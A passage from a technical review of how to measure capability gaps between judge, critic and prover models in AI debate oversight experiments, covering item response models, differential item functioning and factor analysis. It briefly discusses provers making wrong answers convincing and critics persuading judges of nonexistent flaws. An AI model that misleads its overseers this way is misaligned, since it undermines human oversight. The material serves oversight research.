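Elasky and colleagues then replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B and kept every transcript the same. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score with debate barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.7%, while its score with consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%. The stronger judge could already detect most of what the critic would have pointed out. Because only the judge changed, this is better evidence than the comparison of five pairs that the critic-judge gap matters.

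Changing the judge's prompt had an effect almost as large. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the prover's defense and construct its own check. Elasky and colleagues noticed that judges sometimes invented bugs in correct programs, so they tried a simpler prompt without these instructions. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's score on bare solutions rose from 66.1% to 74.6%, and debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points. They regard this smaller gain as the more reliable estimate for this pair. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

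The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed. A prompt can therefore change how well a model judges without changing its solve rate, so an estimate of judging ability applies to a model together with its prompt.

#### How far five pairs can go

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that is well supported within their experiments, not an established law. They tested only five critic-judge pairs. In both pairs where debate failed, the critic had no useful advantage and the judge also stopped checking, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more. We also can't fully separate the effect of the critic-judge gap from that of general capability, because the pairs where debate helped were also the most capable. The two null results rule out gains larger than about three to five points, but not smaller ones.

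The researchers chose code and puzzles because an automatic test could determine who was right, though such tests can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to make judges accept far more wrong programs. The researchers traced this to the benchmark and found quality problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, but its test required one day fewer. A judge who accepted a program that followed the instructions would have been scored as too lenient.

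### Statistical models that include the judge

Item response models can treat a judge either as a source of error in measuring someone else or as the test-taker. Only models of the second kind estimate the ability that an oversight experiment needs to measure.

*GIM* belongs to the former group. Language models grade the answers to its 820 problems, usually against a list of criteria, and the benchmark's statistical model has a term for each judge's leniency:

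y = a(θ − b) + γ + error

Here y is the log-odds of the score, θ the ability of the model that wrote the answer, and a and b the discrimination and difficulty of the problem. The judge's leniency is γ, and the five values average zero:

| Judge | Leniency γ | Error in θ without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.21 | −0.18 |
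| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.54 | −0.35 |

The most lenient and the strictest judge are 1.10 logits apart on the scale of scores. If Gemini 3 Flash graded the prover's answers and Claude 4.5 Haiku graded the weaker model's, this difference would widen the measured capability gap by about 0.7 on the ability scale, where all the models in the study span only a little over 3. After the correction for leniency, abilities estimated from any one of the five judges are within about 0.13 of the joint estimate on average. A judge from outside the panel must first grade the existing answers so that researchers can estimate its leniency.

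Using a single γ assumes that a judge is equally lenient everywhere and that all judges separate good answers from bad ones equally well. The five judges agreed closely about which models were strongest, so these assumptions work for ranking models. The judges agreed less on whether an answer had followed stated constraints than on quantitative reasoning. They also had a reference answer, which a judge in a debate does not have.

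Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, asked whether a judge gives consistent ratings. They used a graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to ratings such as 1 to 5:

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − β_k))

In this formula, θ is the quality of the text under review, not the judge's ability. The thresholds β_k are the levels of quality at which the rating tends to rise to k, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. The discrimination α is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Choi and colleagues fitted α and β separately for four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms.

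They then applied two tests to each judge. Its ratings had to reflect quality in much the same way under all four prompts, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to come from real differences rather than estimation error. None of the seven judges passed both tests on every task. GPT-4o passed easily when rating the relevance of summaries, but all seven failed the 70% test when rating whether a line of dialogue was understandable, scoring between 34% and 53%.

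A judge can pass these tests and still be wrong. The model estimates quality from the judge's own ratings, so it can show that a judge is consistent, but not that it is measuring correctness. When the judges rated generated images, between 80% and 96% of the variation counted as real differences in quality, but their ratings barely correlated with people's. A judge that always preferred longer arguments could also be perfectly consistent.

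The ability that matters for oversight appears in Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. Seventeen open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, graded pupils' answers to science questions. Each grader had to choose one of five labels, such as "correct" or "contradictory", and experts had already labelled the answers. The probability that grader i labels answer j correctly is:

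P = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ + uᵢₜ)

Now θ is the grader's ability and b is how hard the pupil's answer is to grade, regardless of how hard the science question is. The term u accounts for a grader being unusually good or bad at grading a particular question, t, so the answers to each question are treated as a testlet. When Cong and colleagues split the answers to each question in half, the ability estimates from the two halves correlated above 0.99. Difficulty estimates from different halves of the graders were less consistent, with a correlation of about 0.79.

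Graders with similar averages could differ on the hardest answers. In one dataset, Gemma-3-12B graded about 16.6% of the hardest fifth correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B about 2.1%. Both figures are below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the hardest fifth is defined as the answers these same graders most often got wrong. A strong prover's mistakes are likely to be hard to detect, so a judge's average over easy and hard answers may be a poor guide to its performance in a debate. The differences also suggest that a single ability score per grader doesn't fully describe the results, since under the psychometric model the log-odds of success fall at the same rate for every grader as difficulty increases.

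JudgeBench tests judging more directly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes it as a benchmark of paired responses that differ in correctness, where the judge has to pick the right one. The pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and each appears in both orders to expose any preference for the first or second position. On its *JudgeBench* page, Stanford AIMS Lab fits a Rasch model to the results of 19 judges on 350 pairs.

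To test the fit, the lab held back a fifth of the results. When the model compared a correct verdict with an incorrect one from this set, it assigned the correct one the higher probability of success about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the results used for fitting, the figure was 86%. The scale therefore has some predictive value, but it's a weak basis for fine distinctions. There are only 2,897 results, fewer than half the 6,650 possible combinations of judge and pair, and one judge's results were so uniform that it has no finite ability estimate. JudgeBench could help an experimenter choose a weaker or stronger judge, but it doesn't measure how that judge would handle an argument designed to mislead it.

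### A gap for each role in a debate

A debate calls for at least three skills. The prover has to persuade, the critic has to find flaws and explain them, and the judge has to decide. A model may be strong in one role and weak in another, so "the capability gap" between two models could be several different numbers.

The natural measure for judging is the critic-judge gap in logits. Both models would classify the same solutions without discussion, and the gap would be the difference between their estimated abilities at that task. This is usually the most the judge could gain by adopting the critic's verdicts. The gain may be smaller if the two models make the same mistakes.

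A critic has to do more than classify a solution as right or wrong. It can be right that a program is wrong and still name the wrong flaw, or it can persuade the judge of a flaw that doesn't exist. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, but in fewer than 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace through a program looks plausible to a judge who can't run it, whereas a false claim about a puzzle is easy to check against the worked examples. A scale for criticism would have to give credit for valid objections that the judge can use, not just for the right verdict.

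A prover makes the judge's task easier when it explains a right answer clearly and harder when it makes a wrong answer convincing. Only the second skill counts against the overseer, but the two may grow together. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize and were also better critics. A new generation of models could therefore widen the gap between prover and judge while narrowing the one between prover and critic, or leave the balance much the same.

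An item response model could give each role its own term. For a wrong answer, it might take this form:

log-odds of rejection = judge's skill + critic's skill − prover's persuasiveness − difficulty of the flaw

A second equation for right answers would prevent a judge from appearing skilled just because it is strict. The model also assumes that the judge's skill and the critic's skill simply add together. The Qwen results count against this assumption, because a better judge gained much less from the same critic. The model would therefore need another term for how the two skills combine.

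Estimating these quantities requires experiments in which each judge is paired with several provers and critics, and each critic with several judges. Five fixed pairs aren't enough, because a strong judge with a weak critic could produce the same results as a weak judge with a strong critic. Elasky and colleagues swapped only the judge, which begins to separate the roles. Engels and colleagues took a similar step in 2025 by fitting separate Elo ratings (strength scores based on wins and losses) for models as overseers and as the overseen.

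## Items that are unequally hard for models of equal ability

An item can be harder for one developer's models than for another developer's equally able models, for example because of a gap in the first developer's training data. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). If many items in a test are harder in this way for the judge's family of models, the judge will look weaker than it is and the capability gap will look too wide.

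A difference in scores between two model families doesn't establish DIF, because one family may simply be weaker. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) explains that researchers have to compare test-takers of the same ability. An item that is still harder for one family in this comparison needs inspection, but it isn't necessarily unfair.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of a right answer are a(θ − b). If a and b can both vary between two groups, equally able members of the groups differ in their log-odds by:

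difference = δ + γθ

Here γ is the difference in the item's discrimination, and δ is the difference in log-odds at an ability of zero. When γ is zero, the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every ability, which is uniform DIF. Otherwise the amount varies with ability, which is non-uniform DIF.

Suppose δ is −1 for the judge's family. With uniform DIF, the item is one logit harder for every model in that family. If γ is 0.5, the item is one logit harder at an ability of 0, equally hard at 2 and one logit easier at 4. The item could then bias ability estimates downward for a weak judge and upward for a strong one.

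### Testing an item

The simplest tests sort models into bands by total score and compare the two groups within each band. Here are invented results on one item for 200 models in a fairly strong band:

| Family | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's | 80 | 20 |
| Judge's | 60 | 40 |

The odds of a right answer are 4 in the prover's family and 1.5 in the judge's, so the odds ratio is 2.67. Suppose that in a weaker band 40 of 100 models from the prover's family and 20 of 100 from the judge's get the item right. The ratio is again 2.67. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one estimate:

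α = Σ(A × D / n) / Σ(B × C / n)

A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the prover's family, C and D are those in the judge's, and n is the number of models in the band. In the example, α is (16 + 16) / (6 + 6), or 2.67. Its natural logarithm is 0.98, so the item is about one logit harder for the judge's family.

School testing programs multiply this logarithm by −2.35 and use the result to sort items into three classes (Maeda and Lu, 2025, *Finding Words Associated with DIF*). An item is in class A (negligible DIF) if the result's absolute value is below 1 or the result is not significantly different from zero. It is in class C (large DIF) if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in class B. The thresholds of 1 and 1.5 are about 0.43 and 0.64 in logits.

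The example item has a value of −2.3 and belongs in class C. With a tenth as many models and the same proportions, it would fall into class A, because the difference would no longer be statistically significant. An item in class A may therefore have large DIF that the researcher had too few models to detect.

Mantel-Haenszel can also miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose the results in the weaker band are reversed, with 20 right answers from the prover's family and 40 from the judge's. Then α is (16 + 6) / (6 + 16) = 1, which suggests no DIF, even though the families differ by a logit in both bands.

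Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It predicts the answer to an item from the model's total score, S, and its group, G, which is 0 for one family and 1 for the other:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures uniform DIF. A nonzero β₃ means that the difference between the groups changes with the score, so the DIF is non-uniform.

Both methods use the total score as a stand-in for ability. Wallin and Huang point out that this works well under the Rasch model. Under the two-parameter model, an item without DIF can appear to have it when one group is stronger on average.

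A third approach compares two item response models. The researcher fits one in which the item has the same parameters for both groups and another in which they can differ, then doubles the difference in log-likelihood. The researcher flags the item if the result exceeds 3.84 when only the difficulty can differ, or 5.99 when the discrimination can differ too. These thresholds wrongly flag about 5% of items that work the same way for both groups, or about 50 in 1,000, so large benchmarks need a stricter threshold.

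### Choosing and purifying anchors

Comparing item parameters between groups requires a common scale, which usually comes from anchor items. Wallin and Huang give an example in which three items are equally hard for two groups, a fourth is 0.6 logits easier for the second group, and a fifth is 0.8 logits easier. A researcher who uses the fifth item as the anchor will wrongly conclude that the first three are 0.8 logits harder for the second group and the fourth is 0.2 logits harder. The second group's estimated average ability will rise by 0.8 logits. If that group is the judge's family, a true gap of one logit will appear to be only 0.2. The correct and incorrect versions predict exactly the same answers, so comparing their fit can't reveal the mistake.

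Researchers who don't know which items are free of DIF often use purification. They start with all the items as anchors, test each one for DIF, remove those that have it, and estimate ability again from the rest. They then retest every item against the new estimates, and repeat until the set of anchors stops changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

This can fail if the initial set is bad enough. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the result may depend on the starting set and the order of the steps, and that some of the final anchors may still have DIF. The significance tests that follow can also produce too many false alarms, because they don't account for the uncertainty in choosing the anchors.

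*DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) treats DIF detection without known anchors as an ill-posed problem that needs a further assumption, usually that relatively few items have DIF. In Wallin and Huang's example, choosing the scale on which the median difference between the groups is zero gives the right answer because three of the five items have no DIF. If three had been easier for the second group, the same rule would have given the wrong scale.

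Some comparisons don't need an anchor. From the answers alone, the researcher can tell that, relative to the first item, the fifth is 0.8 logits easier for one group than for the other. But to measure the gap between the groups, the researcher also needs to know which of the two items is responsible for this difference, and can't learn that from the answers.

### How DIF changes the gap

Suppose a test has 100 items of difficulty 0, but 30 of them are one logit harder for models in the judge's family. A judge with an ability of 0 gets 50% of the 70 unaffected items right and 27% of the other 30, so it scores 43% overall instead of 50%. The Rasch model converts this score to an ability of −0.28, so a prover with an ability of 1 will appear to be 1.28 logits ahead instead of 1. The error is roughly the average shift across the test, 30 × 1 / 100 = 0.3 logits.

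The error can be much larger if the affected items are the only ones near the judge's level. If the 70 sound items have a difficulty of −4, the judge gets nearly all of them right, and they provide little information about its ability. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the other 30, which makes the estimated gap almost 0.8 logits too wide.

DIF in opposite directions can cancel out. If 15 items are one logit harder for the judge's family and 15 are one logit easier, the original test gives the right gap. Whether the gap is wrong therefore depends on whether the flagged items mostly favor one side, not just on how many there are.

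Adding items reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce this bias if the new items have the same fault. An experimenter might choose two pairs of models, one tested in chemistry and one in history, because each pair has a measured gap of 1.3 logits. If only the chemistry test has the fault, the true gaps are about 1.0 in chemistry and 1.3 in history.

If every item is harder for the judge's family by the same amount, c, the shift has the same effect as lower ability:

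θ − (b + c) = (θ − c) − b

If every item is one logit harder for a judge with an ability of 0, that judge has the same chance of success on each item as a judge with an ability of −1 facing the original difficulties. No test for differential item functioning (DIF) can tell these cases apart, because every such test assumes that some items, or the items on average, are equally hard for both groups.

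The experimenter needs other evidence, such as a rerun of the test in another answer format to check whether the judge's model family handles the original format badly. If it does, and the debate will require the same format, the handicap is part of the gap that matters there. If the debate won't require that format, the original test overstates the gap.

### Few models and many relatives

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares groups, but an oversight experiment often has only one judge and one prover. When a judge fails an item it should have passed, the cause may be chance, a gap in that model's knowledge, or a weakness common to its model family. Asking the same model many times can rule out chance. Distinguishing a gap in one model from a weakness of the family requires answers from more models in the family.

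Maeda and Lu say a conventional DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers in each group for each item. Few model families are that large, and their members aren't independent. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 questions in MMLU. Removing duplicates left 869 models, which came from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

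Paquin and Jain ran Mantel-Haenszel tests for differential item functioning (DIF), with 319 Llama models as the reference group. They classified 42.9% of the items as B or C for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar models and 30.2% for Yi models. They still found more DIF in science and mathematics than in other subjects after a second pass with purified anchors.

These rates are high by the standards of school testing. When Maeda and Lu compared girls and boys, only about 6% of items reached the size threshold for class B, partly because people who write school tests try to avoid such differences. Fine-tuned copies of one base model may also inflate the rates for language models, though their shared quirks still matter to an experimenter whose judge is one of the copies.

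Item difficulty also changes between generations of models. Paquin and Jain estimated it separately from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 later ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83, but measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97. An experiment with an old judge and a new prover may therefore have differential item functioning (DIF) even if both models come from the same developer.

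The practical effect depends on how close the models' scores are. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined five model families on five benchmarks. They filtered the items in three rounds, each time keeping the half with the smallest differences between families while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. To limit the influence of related models, they split the models by publisher, chose items using one half of the models and scored the other half.

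Overall rankings barely changed, with 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapping places. But among pairs that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped on four of the benchmarks, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random selections of the same length. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, these close pairs swapped no more often than with random selections.

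DIF between families explains only part of this effect, since close pairs within the same family also swapped about 10 points more often than they did with random selections. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. DIF is therefore unlikely to reverse the roles of judge and prover when the gap is wide, but it could easily spoil an attempt to match narrow gaps.

### The same items in different languages

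Translated benchmarks make DIF easier to study because the same models can answer every version of an item. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open models on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on a version of MMLU in seven languages. They estimated item difficulties separately for each language and compared them with the English ones. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

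On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The mean absolute shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. On MMLU, the share of such items ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. An experimenter who calibrates a test in English and then uses it in Swahili could badly misjudge the difficulty of individual items.

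The percentages exclude the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. On MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested items is about 90 items, or 36% of all 250. The mean shifts cover all tested items, including those without significant DIF. Random error also inflates these shifts, because it makes even identical difficulties look different. This may be why MMLU had a larger mean shift than MGSM but fewer items with significant DIF. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a frontier prover.

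Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) had made the opposite assumption in June, in *The Masked Advantage*. They gave each question the same difficulty in every language and attributed any remaining difference to the model's ability in that language. Across roughly 80 models and 13 languages other than English, ability on questions that need no local knowledge averaged 0.79 logits lower in the local language than in English. On questions about local culture, the comparison shifted toward the local language in 98% of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models can reach local knowledge more easily through the local language, even when weaker command of the language hides this advantage.

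The November results don't by themselves refute the figure of 0.79, because if translation makes some items harder and others easier, the shifts may cancel out. An average shift in one direction would distort the figure, but Dhar and colleagues could not detect one because they assumed that the anchors' average shift was zero.

The conclusion about local knowledge depends more heavily on the assumption. The general questions were originally in English, while the cultural ones were in the local language and Zhang and colleagues translated them into English. If translation made every question 0.35 logits harder, it would lower measured ability in the local language on the general questions and in English on the cultural ones. Together, these errors would create an apparent local advantage of 0.7 logits, near the low end of the averages the study reports for different groups of languages (0.68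 to 0.95). Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't exclude a small one.

### Are the same items hard for people?

A human judge and a model prover can share a scale only if some items are equally hard for both. Evidence on whether such items are common is mixed. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Park and others used 65 language models as test-takers. They fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers, and the resulting item difficulties correlated at only 0.35 with the established values. Other studies have found much closer agreement for some models and tests.

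Two sets of item difficulties can correlate well and still differ greatly in level. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which difficulties from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.83 with human ones, but the typical error was 1.9 logits on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

In their own experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared language models with 536 pupils on 15 fraction problems. They first asked each of eight model configurations to predict a typical pupil's answers. The rank correlation between the item difficulties estimated from these predictions and those estimated from the pupils' answers ranged from 0 to 0.66. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning, it was 0.24, and the typical error was 6.3 logits. Much of this error was probably a shift common to all the items. The models answered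 too well, and because their answers were fitted separately, with average ability set to zero, their high ability made the items look easier.

Zhou and colleagues then told the models which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary pupil had mastered. With skills assigned at random, Gemini's correlation rose to 0.86 and its typical error fell to 1.3 logits. When the mix of skills matched that of the real pupils, the correlation was 0.90 and the error 0.9 logits. Matching the mix required the real pupils' answers, which an experimenter with a new test wouldn't have. An error of 0.9 logits could be as large as the capability gap under study. Some smaller models improved little or not at all.

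Experimenters might instead ask a model to estimate how hard each item is for people. Wang and colleagues tried this with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, sorted into easy, medium and hard. On the 217 questions kept for the final comparison, GPT-4.1 did best among the prompted models, with an agreement of 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It correctly labeled 43% of the hard questions. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, correctly labeled about 5% of them and labeled 92% of the medium questions easy.

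The stronger models could still put the items in roughly the right order. At default settings, GPT-5's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, against 0.50 for GPT-4.1. They mainly erred by placing the items too low. In a separate test with a slightly smaller set of questions, telling GPT-5 to act as a weak student raised its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43. A strong prover may therefore be useful for ranking items before a trial with people, but its estimates can't show how far above a human judge it is.

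### Should researchers remove items with DIF?

Removing every item with DIF can change what the test measures. Maeda and Lu examined 42,180 mathematics and English items from US school tests. They trained language models to predict DIF from an item's wording, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. Many were terms from the subjects being tested, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation". Maeda and Lu concluded that much of the DIF reflected content that the test designers had included on purpose.

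Items about writing, for example, tended to favor girls. This could mean that girls write better than boys with the same total score. Boys would then do better on the other items, but the writing items stand out because there are fewer of them. Removing the writing items would reduce DIF, but the test would no longer measure writing. The evidence is indirect, since a word can accompany DIF without causing it. The models' predictions also explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups.

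The same reasoning applies to a capability gap. Suppose 30 of 100 mathematics items are about geometry, and geometry is one logit harder for the judge's family than for other equally able models. Removing those items reduces the measured gap from about 1.3 logits to 1. The gap of 1.3 describes the experiment better if 30% of the debates will be about geometry, and the gap of 1 describes it better if none will be. A group of related items that all favor the same side may also indicate that the test measures more than one ability.

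Removing or repairing an item is justified when its unequal difficulty comes from a fault unrelated to the ability to follow a debate, such as a mistranslated question, a wrong answer key or a grading rule that rejects one model family's way of writing numbers. Dhar and colleagues suggest checking items individually, then retranslating or removing the faulty ones. An experimenter can also calculate the gap with and without the disputed items. The decision matters little if the two results are close, but if they differ by half a logit, readers need both figures and the reason for preferring one.

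## When one ability score is not enough

If the geometry items in a mathematics test are unusually hard for one family of models, the reason may be that geometry is a separate ability, not that the test is flawed. Most of the item response models in earlier sections can't represent this because they give each AI model a single ability. They assume that this ability explains all the correlation between answers to different items, and that the stronger of two models has the better chance on every item. If these assumptions fail, a prover can be far ahead of its judge on some items and behind on others, and a single gap is an average that depends on the test's mix of items.

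### How many abilities?

Factor analysis is used to find a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes the scores of 96 language model configurations on twelve benchmarks, where each configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The variation in the standardized scores splits into twelve uncorrelated components, whose sizes, called eigenvalues, add up to 12. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, so one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

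Even random numbers produce some large components. Parallel analysis therefore generates many random tables of the same shape as the data and keeps only the data's components that exceed at least 95% of their random counterparts. Zhu's first eigenvalue was well above its threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57, so the method kept only one factor.

Researchers also test how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. RMSEA measures the remaining misfit and should be below about 0.06. CFI measures the improvement over assuming that the benchmarks are unrelated and should be above about 0.95. The criteria often give different numbers of factors. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60 models, and notes that the count depends on the retention rule as much as on the data.

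### The case for one general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variation that a general factor explains at 40% to 50%. They found the same pattern in 591 language models on 12 tests, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. According to Zhu, the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data was 0.73, so the language models were more consistent across tests than people are.

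Later studies found similar results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. This second result is not independent of Zhu's, because both used data from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

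Prediction is a more demanding test than correlation. Zhu hid four benchmarks of economically useful work, one at a time, and predicted each one's scores from a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81% with the best-fitting method, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. An experimenter who only needs a judge that is clearly weaker than the prover therefore loses little by relying on one score.

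One score is less adequate for matching pairs of models by their capability gap. Zhu's predictions from the average were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations for one configuration. If the errors for judge and prover are independent, the typical error in the gap is about 0.67 standard deviations. An error that size matters little when the two models are three standard deviations apart, but it could easily make two pairs with different gaps look matched.

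### How scale produces a general factor

Suppose coding, translation and mathematics were unrelated abilities among language models of the same size, but all three improved with size. On a leaderboard that mixed small and large models, scores in the three subjects would be strongly correlated, and factor analysis would find a general factor. That factor would help predict how a large model compares with a small one, but it would be useless for comparing two models of the same size. Krakauer describes a similar effect over time, in which developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models do better than early ones at everything.

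In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) measured how much model size contributes to the general factor in test scores, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. In a standard factor analysis, the general factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

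Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included size and used a curved relationship between ability and score. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain the change, although Kearns attributes the original dominance to size. In Zhu's data, converting scores to log-odds had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The way scores are scaled or related to ability can therefore determine whether there appears to be one ability or several.

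Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the date's influence lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so the drop may be due to chance. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models are better partly through better training.

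Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. One component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this, and stresses that a general factor summarizes correlations without identifying their cause, which could be a shared architecture, overlapping training data or the steady improvement of later models.

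Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 open models to items from six benchmarks. A single factor had an RMSEA of 0.06, at the edge of the usual limit. They preferred a bifactor structure, which gives each language model a general ability, g, and a separate ability, s, for each benchmark:

P = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)

Here k is the benchmark the item comes from. In Hardy and colleagues' test on held-back answers, the bifactor structure gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one 95% of the time, against 90% for a single factor.

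In their results, a tenfold increase in parameters raised g by about 1.05 units but hardly changed five of the six specific abilities. The exception was the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which rose by 0.52. Training had more uneven effects. Instruction tuning was associated with a gain of 1.82 in the ability specific to following instructions and a loss of 1.03 in the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. A judge and prover that differ in size may therefore differ mainly in g, in which case a general score may be enough to describe the gap. Two models with different training may differ mainly in specific abilities.

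None of the structures explained all the correlations between items. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the items between benchmarks, the flexible structures still fitted well, so a benchmark's name is only a rough guide to which items belong together. They conclude that a strong general factor exists, but that treating the answers as products of one ability is untenable.

### Multidimensional item response theory

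Multidimensional IRT gives each AI model a list of abilities, θ, and each item a matching list of discriminations, a:

P = σ(a·θ − b)

The term a·θ is the sum of the abilities, each multiplied by the item's discrimination for that ability. With two abilities, it is a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. An AI model has a 50% chance of getting the item right when this sum equals b.

Suppose the two abilities are mathematics and language, with the judge at (0, 1) and the prover at (2, 1). On items where b is 0, they would perform as follows:

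| Item | a | Prover | Judge | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | (1, 0) | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Pure language | (0, 1) | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Word problem | (0.5, 0.5) | 82% | 62% | 1 |

The gap on any item is:

gap = a·(θ(prover) − θ(judge))

A test with equal numbers of pure mathematics and pure language items would give average scores of 81% and 62%. From these scores, a Rasch model that treated all items as equally difficult would estimate a gap of about 0.95 logits. That is less than half the true gap for a debate about mathematics, and far too large for one about language. If the judge were at (0, 2) instead, it would be two logits behind in mathematics but one ahead in language, so which model was stronger overall would depend on how we weighted the subjects.

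#### The choice of axes

The answers don't determine which abilities the axes represent. An analyst could replace mathematics and language with an overall level, (mathematics + language)/√2, and a tilt towards mathematics, (mathematics − language)/√2. The judge would move to (0.71, −0.71) and the prover to (2.12, 0.71), so the prover would lead by 1.41 on both axes instead of leading by 2 in mathematics and tying in language. The items' discriminations would also change, from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) for the pure mathematics item. Every prediction would stay the same, including the two-logit gap on that item.

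Analysts usually choose axes so that each item depends mainly on one ability, then name the abilities after reading the items. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the choice of axes is still a convention. A gap "on the second factor" therefore means little without the items that define that factor, while the gap on a stated set of items is the same whichever axes are chosen.

#### When strength cannot make up for weakness

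In the formula above, a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. On an item with a = (1, 1) and b = 0, a model at (3, −3) has the same 50% chance as a model at (0, 0). This is unrealistic for a mathematics problem in a language that the first model can barely read. A non-compensatory model multiplies the chances of meeting each demand:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If both difficulties are 0, the model at (0, 0) now succeeds 25% of the time and the one at (3, −3) only 4.5% of the time.

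The capability gap then also depends on the item's difficulty. For the judge at (0, 1) and the prover at (2, 1), the gap is about 1.1 logits when both difficulties are 0. If the language difficulty rises to 3, the gap shrinks to about 0.6, because both models usually fail to understand the question and the prover's greater mathematical ability rarely helps. If the language is very easy, the gap approaches the full 2 logits.

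### Two planning abilities

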